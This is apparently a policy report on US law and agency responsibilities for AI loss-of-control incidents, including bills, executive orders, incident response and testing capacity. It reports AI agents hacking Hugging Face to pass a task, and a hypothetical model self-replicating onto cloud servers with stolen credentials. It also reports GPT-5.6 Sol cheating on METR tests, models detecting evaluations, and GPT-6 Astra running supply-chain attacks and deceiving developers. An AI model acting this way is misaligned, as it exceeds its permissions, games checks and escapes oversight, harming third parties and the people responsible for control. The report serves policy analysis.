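Hawley and Murphy announced a bill on 1 October, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that addresses the problem of intent more directly. It would let prosecutors focus on how a company built or ran an agent instead of whether anyone meant it to break into a computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September that the Hugging Face attack was a concrete example of the gaps in current law, LaCasse reported.

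The bill has separate rules for operators, who put an agent to work, and developers, who create it. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block operators and developers that commit or attempt a hacking offense.

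The distinction between operators and developers matters when one company sells an agent to another. Dickinson Wright notes that a major AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can determine which company pays a civil claim, but it cannot protect a developer from prosecution. In the example, the developer was running its own model, so it is also the operator and would have no customer to hold responsible.

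The bill would make a prosecution in that example much easier because the government would not have to prove that anyone at the developer intended the model to enter the hosting company's servers. It could use the developer's own tests of the model's hacking skills to show that the developer knew about the danger. A developer that avoided testing to protect itself could still be liable if it had "reason to know" what its model could do, which a leading developer would find difficult to deny after the incidents of 2026.

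The case would probably depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. If no agency has set a standard, a judge or jury has to decide this after the event, and developers have to guess what a court will accept. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to record their risk assessments and their reasons for reducing any safeguards, to protect themselves against claims of recklessness. These records could help a careful company, but a court would see them only if someone brought a case.

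Hawley said at the hearing that developers might pay more attention to training if they knew they would be responsible for "the bad stuff their agents did", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Ohm suggested going further by making developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths linked to an AI cyber incident. Victims would not have to prove that the company had been careless, but liability would still apply only after someone was hurt.

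The bill would also not cover self-replication that involves no hacking. If the model had rented its outside servers through the developer's own cloud account, the hosting company would have accepted a normal order from a paying customer, so there would probably be no unauthorized access and no offense under the bill. The copies would still be outside the developer's control, and no federal agency would be responsible for finding them.

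## Which frontier AI duties have presidents given to which agencies?

Presidents Biden and Trump have both given federal agencies work on frontier AI, some of it related to loss of control. Biden made developers report the results of certain safety tests, including tests of self-replication, to the Commerce Department until Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's directives mostly concern hacking and rely on voluntary cooperation from companies. In October 2026 he set up a task force that has commissioned a study of "model control". Neither president has made one agency responsible for what happens when a developer loses control of a model.

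### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such threats: making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Under the third example, a model could qualify because of how it might behave, even if nobody misused it.

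The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop these models. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, those results had to include any from tests of "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The duty initially applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was probably more than any developer had used by then.

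Biden imposed this duty on private companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defense. Critics objected that Congress had written the act to mobilize factories, not to supervise a new technology. Commerce demanded its first reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

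This order might have given Commerce some warning about the self-copying model in the earlier example, because the developer would have had to share the results of any test of whether the model could replicate itself. But the order did not let Commerce block a training run or make a company switch off a model. The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

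### The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 plan

Two other documents divided the work by type of danger: Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies. Between the two, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI.

| Risk | October 2024 memorandum | July 2025 AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute (voluntary testing); National Security Agency (classified testing) | CAISI (testing), with agencies that have cyber expertise |
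| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute (voluntary testing); Energy, Homeland Security and the institute (planning classified tests) | CAISI (testing), with agencies that have weapons expertise |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy Department (classified testing) | CAISI (testing), with agencies that have weapons expertise |
| Autonomous behavior | AI Safety Institute (voluntary testing) | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (research), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
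| Incident response | AI Safety Institute (passing warnings and advice to developers) | NIST, including CAISI (standards); CISA (updating its response playbooks) |

The memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models. The tests had to assess, among other things, whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The institute could already do this because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

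The word "malicious" also didn't describe misalignment well. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score, and a tester looking for malice might not have thought to give them an impossible task.

Trump's plan treated autonomous behavior mainly as a research problem. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term military research, was to lead a program on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. The plan called for this research because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to rely on in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The plan named cyberattacks and weapons among the risks CAISI should test for, but not autonomous behavior.

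The memorandum assigned testing and the plan assigned research, but neither gave any agency authority over developers. If the institute had found during a test that a model could copy itself to outside servers, it could have told the developer and recommended a fix, but the developer would have been free to ignore the recommendation.

### The June 2026 order

Trump assigned these duties in most detail in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a voluntary review of new models, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials.

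The agencies use classified tests to measure how good a model is at hacking, and the NSA's director decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government can help choose those partners, whose early access gives them time to fix their own security weaknesses before the model spreads more widely.

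Biden's definition included models that might evade human control, whereas this review covers only models with "advanced cyber capabilities". The two groups overlap, because a model that can escape from a secure network is probably a good hacker. Reviewers might also notice signs of misalignment while testing for something else. But a model that deceived its developer without being unusually good at hacking would not qualify for review.

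The timing is also a problem because the 30 days of access come before a planned release, although a developer can ask the government about a model that is still under development. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach, so this review would probably have missed it. A model that escapes by itself is a threat from inside the company, but the Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from outside attackers.

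The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, but it could not remove the hacking law's intent requirement.

It is hard to tell from outside which agency runs the reviews. The order had the NSA decide which models to cover and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. But *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Commerce was managing the reviews, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

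The document setting out the arrangement is not public. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on 4 August and told them the administration would not release the document. Some people in the industry worried that other developers would not know enough about the reviews to volunteer for them.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the government's own use of AI for national security. It requires military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service). It also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

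This language is unusually direct about control, and it includes a named official and a deadline. But it applies to the government only as a customer. The Pentagon could refuse to buy a model that it could not reliably shut down, while the developer could still use that model internally.

### The White House Accord and a new definition

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes its four layers of controls:

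- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

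The first layer comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the June order. It also applies during training, so it would cover a prototype that the company never planned to release. But the reports go no further than the board of directors. If the internal team discovered that a model had copied itself to a hosting company's servers, none of the four layers would require anyone to tell the government.

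The signatories will also set the standards themselves at regular meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

Several administration officials, including Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, think the voluntary accord's outside audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight, Curi reported. Companies that depart from their commitments risk deception claims, and the SEC could also act if a public company's departure had materially misled investors, Arnold & Porter notes.

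But a company that openly admitted its controls were weak would face much less legal risk under securities law, even though its models would be no safer. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed the same day to rename AI, gave no agency any duties over dangerous models. In it, Trump asked his science adviser to submit a draft definition by 28 November and assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. The order does not specify whether the draft will be public.

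The wording of the current definition of AI could matter for loss of control. It covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", but a misaligned system may be pursuing objectives that no human defined. A developer's lawyers could argue that such a system falls outside the definition. A court would probably still call it AI, because it can work toward human goals. Congress could rule out the argument by adopting a definition that does not depend on who set the objectives.

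### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of these four leaders comes from the Commerce or Energy departments, which did much of the testing under the earlier documents. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

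The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report to Trump is due 120 days later, in mid-February 2027, about six weeks after the bills now before Congress lapse.

The charter starts modestly, treating industry as the main manager of AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* account. The group will review how companies report incidents to the government and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". If it keeps to that limit, it cannot fix the gaps in those authorities.

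Under its charter, the Force may also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Its work can continue beyond 120 days or move to a government agency, so it could eventually lead to a permanent office.

The leaders have split the work. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists committees on reporting and response under Michael, critical infrastructure under Kupor, and law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a separate group on carrying out the accord. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department's main contact with the Force is its new task force.

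Michael's committee has the job closest to loss of control. It will design a system for companies to give early warnings of what the White House calls "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*). A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, so at least one of the named categories is about misuse by people. A model breaking into another company's servers would count as a breach or a hack, but if it rented the servers through its developer's account, that might fit only under "other issues", and the developer would have to decide whether to report it.

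In October the Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. A company that reported late might lose the administration's goodwill, but it would not be breaking any rule the Force had made.

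At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The council will study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last area could include whether developers can detect and shut down a misbehaving model, or it could mainly concern who should pay when a model causes harm.

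David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, will lead a risk study for the Force, which is apparently the same project. Curi lists Sacks and Michael among officials who worry that regulation could slow development or reduce competition. Their views don't determine the council's findings, and the council can only give advice.

### The defense acts

Congress has assigned some related work through the annual defense acts. The fiscal 2026 act created an AI futures steering committee at the Pentagon to develop policy on AI systems more advanced than any that exist. These include artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at any intellectual task. In the bill text quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), the policy covers the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of such systems "by the Department of Defense". The committee can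 therefore plan for the military losing control of its own AI, but not for a private developer losing control of its systems.

A proposal for the fiscal 2027 act has a wider scope. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list drawn up in March by With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, includes a measure to make the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer responsible for "addressing threats posed by artificial general intelligence". Those threats could include a company's runaway model. But this officer's main job is to help the military use data and AI, and the new duty alone would not let the officer inspect a private laboratory.

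### Powers, money and a named owner

None of Trump's directives gives an agency new powers over developers. The June order rules out using its review program to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which means relying on existing law.

Kupor defends this caution, arguing that the worst response would be to regulate as if knowledge about AI were static, because the rules would have unintended consequences. The pace of change since 2023 supports his argument as it applies to detailed technical rules. But Congress could name a responsible agency and let it update the technical standards, as it has done with the FAA.

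Resources for this work are also uncertain. The June order relies on existing appropriations. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the Treasury did not specifically request fiscal 2027 money for it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the resources for testing models are unclear. The Force's leaders all have demanding jobs elsewhere, and its charter guarantees it only four months.

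If a developer reported the self-copying model tomorrow, Michael's committee could receive the warning, Clayton's group could ask whether the developer had kept its promises under the accord, and the Justice Department could investigate possible crimes. The NSA might already know the model from a voluntary review. But under the directives, none of them has a duty to find the copies or make sure that someone else does. Kupor has suggested that the Force may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. If it does, its report would need to specify which agency has that duty.

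## Who would respond if an AI system were copying itself across computer networks?

Under a 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents, the FBI and CISA would probably lead the federal response if an AI system were copying itself across computer networks. But the directive gives neither agency the power to make a private company shut anything down, so the companies whose servers held the copies would have to do most of the work of shutting them down. The government has stronger powers, but they depend on conditions, such as a crime or a foreign threat, that might be missing.

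Suppose the copies are on servers belonging to three cloud companies, two in the United States and one in Germany. One of the American companies notices that a customer's account is running dozens of expensive servers that the customer never ordered. The servers hold the weights of an American developer's frontier model and are exchanging data with servers at the other two companies. The developer confirms that the model is its own and that no employee told it to copy itself. The model used stolen passwords to get into the customers' accounts.

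### Detection

No federal agency routinely looks for runaway models on private servers. Each cloud company watches its own network, mostly for fraud and attacks, and might see only one stolen account. Someone would have to connect the three cases to discover that an AI system was copying itself.

CISA has much more power over the government's own computers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 lets Homeland Security, acting through CISA, issue binding directives to civilian agencies. CISA still uses this power. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a new directive in June, in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*. If a copy of the AI system turned up at the Census Bureau, CISA could order every civilian agency to search for other copies and disconnect the affected machines, but it could only advise the three cloud companies.

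Under a June 2026 memorandum, the NSA's director can issue emergency directives for national security systems, such as classified military networks (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). These directives don't cover ordinary commercial servers either.

The developer might have had earlier warnings. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. It also found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

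The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Copies of an AI system at three companies would be at level 2 or above, but an official could recognize this only if the companies shared their findings.

### Notice

The developer would have no general duty under federal law to report losing control of a model. A 2022 law provides for critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but it covers only the companies and incidents that CISA's rules specify. The misuse of a few customer accounts might not count as a substantial incident.

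Federal agencies have asked developers to report incidents voluntarily. "Notify Government" is one of ten recommendations in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. The document defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident differs from an ordinary cyber incident because the system is the source rather than the target.

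The escape in this example clearly meets the definition of a control incident. It would not if an attacker had hidden instructions on a website that made the model copy itself, because the agencies would treat the model's actions as instructed. The developer might not know whether an attacker was responsible until it had studied the model's records, and a sensible company would report the escape before finding out.

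Three states have enacted laws that require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents:

- **California:** Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.
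- **New York:** Developers must report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The deadline is 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- **Illinois:** The state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers a similar law, enacted in mid-2026, in consultation with the attorney general.

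The developer might not have to report this escape even where such a law is in force. California's definition of a reportable incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it has a similar condition for stolen weights. Nobody in the example has been hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so the developer would need to know how the model escaped to tell whether it had to report.

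The California office may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. The cloud company that found the copies would have no duty under the California law unless it was also a frontier developer.

European regulators might learn of such an incident before the US government does, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But lawyers disagree about what the duty covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of free software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

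### Leadership

Once federal officials knew, they would probably turn to Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. It covers any event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes the integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of computers or data (White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016)). The definition does not require a human attacker, so the AI's use of the stolen accounts would qualify, though its use of servers rented through the developer's own account might not.

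The directive divides the response among three lead agencies:

- **The FBI** leads the "threat response". It investigates, collects evidence, looks for other victims and finds ways to disrupt the threat.
- **Homeland Security** leads the "asset response", now through CISA. It helps victims protect their systems and warns others who may be at risk.
- **The Office of the Director of National Intelligence** leads intelligence support, which includes analyzing the threat and identifying what the government does not know.

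An official message quoted by Government Technology compared a cyber incident to arson, with the asset responders as the firefighters. The FBI is more like the arson investigators. The two jobs could conflict if an AI system were copying itself, because the FBI might want to leave a server running to learn what the copies were doing, while CISA might want the company to turn it off.

Agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a significant incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public safety. The National Security Council can order the group's formation, or two agencies that normally take part in national cyber coordination can request it. The group can also include companies and other agencies. CAISI could therefore contribute experts, although the directive predates CAISI and gives it no role.

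The group has no commander. The directive says the group does not "alter agency authorities", and each agency normally keeps control of its own people and equipment. If the FBI and CISA could not agree about the server, the dispute would go to the White House. Even if they agreed, they could not use the directive to force the cloud company to follow their advice.

The directive appears to remain in force. The Trump administration planned to re-examine the policies that govern responses to major cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). The administration does not appear to have published a replacement.

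The more detailed National Cyber Incident Response Plan also dates from 2016. It is based on the directive and the National Cybersecurity Protection Act of 2014, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025, but it does not appear to have issued a final version, so the 2016 plan still seems to be current.

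The White House is also replacing the national cyber director, who would be expected to help settle disputes between agencies. Geller (2026) reported on 19 November in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross is leaving after clashing with other officials over AI security. Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, according to SecurityWeek's *President Trump Taps Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026).

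### Containment

The cloud companies could act fastest because they control the servers and their contracts usually let them suspend accounts that break their rules. They would want to isolate the copies from the network, preserve evidence, cancel the stolen passwords and then shut the servers down. The developer could help by telling them how to recognize the model's weights and by stopping the original model.

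The three companies would have difficulty deciding when to act. If one acted alone, copies at the other two could keep working or move elsewhere. If all three waited for a joint plan, the model would have more time to spread. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware scanners may not be enough.

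If a company refused to act, a search warrant would be the FBI's best option. A judge would need probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime and that the servers held evidence of it, but the FBI would not need to name a suspect. Warrants can also allow agents to alter the computers they search. In 2021 a federal judge let the FBI remove malicious software from hundreds of American computers without first asking their owners.

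The FBI would have a stronger case for a warrant in the first few hours, when the stolen passwords would look like the work of a human hacker. If the developer then proved that nobody had told the model to break in, prosecutors would have trouble meeting the hacking law's intent requirement. A warrant to search the cloud servers would not force the developer to stop running the original model.

An American warrant would not bind the German company, so the FBI would have to ask the German police for help. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has a 24-hour network of contacts for urgent requests, such as requests to preserve data. But this cooperation also depends on a criminal investigation, and German law would determine whether the police could seize the servers.

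The president could try four emergency or economic laws, but none of them was written for this situation.

| Law | What it could offer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | Closing or taking over communications facilities | A national emergency for radio; war or a threat of war for wired networks |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders ahead of a company's other customers | A need related to national defense |
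| IEEPA | Blocking foreign-linked property and transactions | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat |
| Stafford Act | Federal money, staff and equipment for states | A presidential declaration, usually at a governor's request |

To use the Communications Act on data centers, the president would probably have to proclaim a war or the threat of one, because data centers mostly communicate over cables. Congress wrote the law for telephones and radio, and a cloud company could argue that its servers are not communications facilities. Closing the company's connections would also cut off its other customers, possibly including hospitals, and would leave the copies of the AI system on its disks.

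The Defense Production Act could help if investigators urgently needed computing power or a security company's staff, because it lets the government require companies to serve it first. That is different from ordering a company to shut down a model. Congress also has to renew most of the act periodically.

Because one of the cloud companies is German, the president could try to use IEEPA to restrict American dealings with it, but this would punish a victim and would not make it delete anything.

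The Stafford Act lets a president declare an emergency to avert "the threat of a catastrophe", before serious damage occurs. A declaration would be useful if the copies disrupted a power grid or a hospital and a state needed help. It would not give the Federal Emergency Management Agency any authority over the developer or the cloud companies.

The military could in theory attack the copies in Germany. Congress has affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct cyber operations abroad, including in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. But no foreign power is behind this model, and Germany is an ally whose own authorities could act. Breaking into a German company's servers without permission would be hard to justify unless the danger was extreme and every other option had failed.

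A newer program is also designed for a different kind of threat. In August 2026 Trump ordered the creation of a program to disrupt foreign criminal organizations online, with help from the private sector (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026)). Vetted cybersecurity companies could carry out operations under government supervision, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026). A model that escaped from an American developer is not a foreign criminal organization, but if criminals had stolen and released the model, investigators might trace it to such a group.

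### Recovery

The three cloud companies would restore their customers' accounts, and CISA could offer the companies technical help. Under the 2016 directive, the government typically leaves a private company to manage an incident's effects on its own business.

Deciding when the developer could safely resume work with the model would be harder. The October practices recommend that companies first verify and strengthen containment, then restart only when their leaders are satisfied. But no federal official would have to approve the restart. OpenAI made that decision itself after the July breach.

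Nobody could be certain that every copy was gone. Investigators could check the three companies' records and look for similar activity elsewhere, but a copy that was switched off or stored on a private machine would be hard to find. The FBI could keep searching as part of a criminal investigation, but would probably stop if prosecutors closed the case.

### Preparing for an incident

Gruetzemacher (2026) of the Transformative Futures Institute points out that researchers have spent much more effort on preventing loss of control than on how to respond to it. His framework combines an immediate response, to contain the system and neutralize the threat, with longer-term work to make infrastructure and institutions more resilient. He focuses on severe cases in which an AI system is outside anyone's control, so some of his measures would be excessive for an incident involving three stolen cloud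 accounts.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) focuses on limiting in advance how much damage a system could do. It recommends controlling where people deploy the system, which tools it can use and what it has permission to do. In the example, the developer might have prevented the escape by keeping the model away from the internet and stored passwords. However, an agent with fewer permissions is also less useful.

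Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. They also recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and practice them. Practice would help because the three cloud companies, the developer, the FBI and the German police would all need to know whom to call. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, titled one chapter of its report on AI incidents "Response capacity exists on paper only".

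RAND has run exercises in which participants play the president's top national security advisers during an AI crisis (RAND). These exercises can reveal disagreements about who should act, but they are not government drills. In 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises with AI companies and other agencies on cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The federal government does not appear to have announced an exercise about a model that escaped its developer.

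China has started to include AI in its emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide gives companies and agencies something to rehearse, though it does not prove that officials could contain a runaway model.

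*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life and that the country should plan to keep functioning through them. For a hospital that relies on one of the three cloud companies, this could mean keeping a backup system elsewhere, so that the company could disconnect its servers without interrupting patients' care.

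## What would an agency need to oversee this risk?

A law could make an agency responsible for loss of control and still leave it unable to oversee the risk. The agency would need six capacities, ranging from access to unreleased models to the legal power to order changes. Congress could provide most of these through funding and a clear statute. Reliable tests are harder to get, because the most capable models sometimes cheat on tests or detect that they are being tested, and a new test can become too easy for them within months.

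### The UK's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is the best existing comparison. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities and behavior, often before their developers release them. Its annual budget is about £66 million, compared with $10 million for CAISI, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

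AISI is a research organization inside the government, not a regulator. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has no power to block a release. In early December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### Access to models

An agency needs to see a model before release to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still fix them. The experience of Britain's AISI shows how easily voluntary access can be lost. In September the Trump administration reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had judged them secure. Britain announced in October that it had regained early access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.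 But its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not promise that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relied on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Without a law requiring access, an American agency would need the companies' consent, though not a foreign government's permission. It would also need access to models while companies are using them internally, as the Hugging Face breach showed. METR (2026), which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, warns that a model might learn to evade its developer's monitoring. METR says checking for this requires "deep access to internal systems", which testers don't normally get before a release.

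The terms of access also matter. OpenAI gave METR the model's unedited reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that let the company review METR's findings before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR cautions against treating its evaluation as formal oversight. A statute could let an agency publish its conclusions while protecting the developer's trade secrets.

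### Staff who can design and judge tests

The agency's staff would have to build realistic tests and notice when a score is misleading. Most people with these skills work for AI companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a credible evaluator will almost inevitably have to hire from these companies. It recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, because an official who expects to return to OpenAI might hesitate to criticize its models.

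Government pay makes hiring harder. AISI's offers for one technical role mostly fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and leading AI companies can pay far more. Congress could let an agency hire faster, as it did for CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor program, but Khan points out that faster hiring would not close the pay gap.

Security clearances can also exclude good candidates. Britain's clearance process is slow and can keep experts who have not lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. An American agency would face a similar problem with foreign researchers. It could require clearances only for staff who work on weapons or classified hacking methods and let others run less sensitive tests.

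### Why testing is the hard part

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring decision. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

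| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 71-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a very capable model would be hard to measure even if it never cheated.

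Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but covered under the other two. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR may well be right, but a regulator could have trouble defending in court a judgment that relied on the company's own numbers.

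Another problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. AISI encountered this when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its September release. The institute gave Astra a security task in a simulated environment and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went beyond the task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means it tampered with software that others rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

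Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

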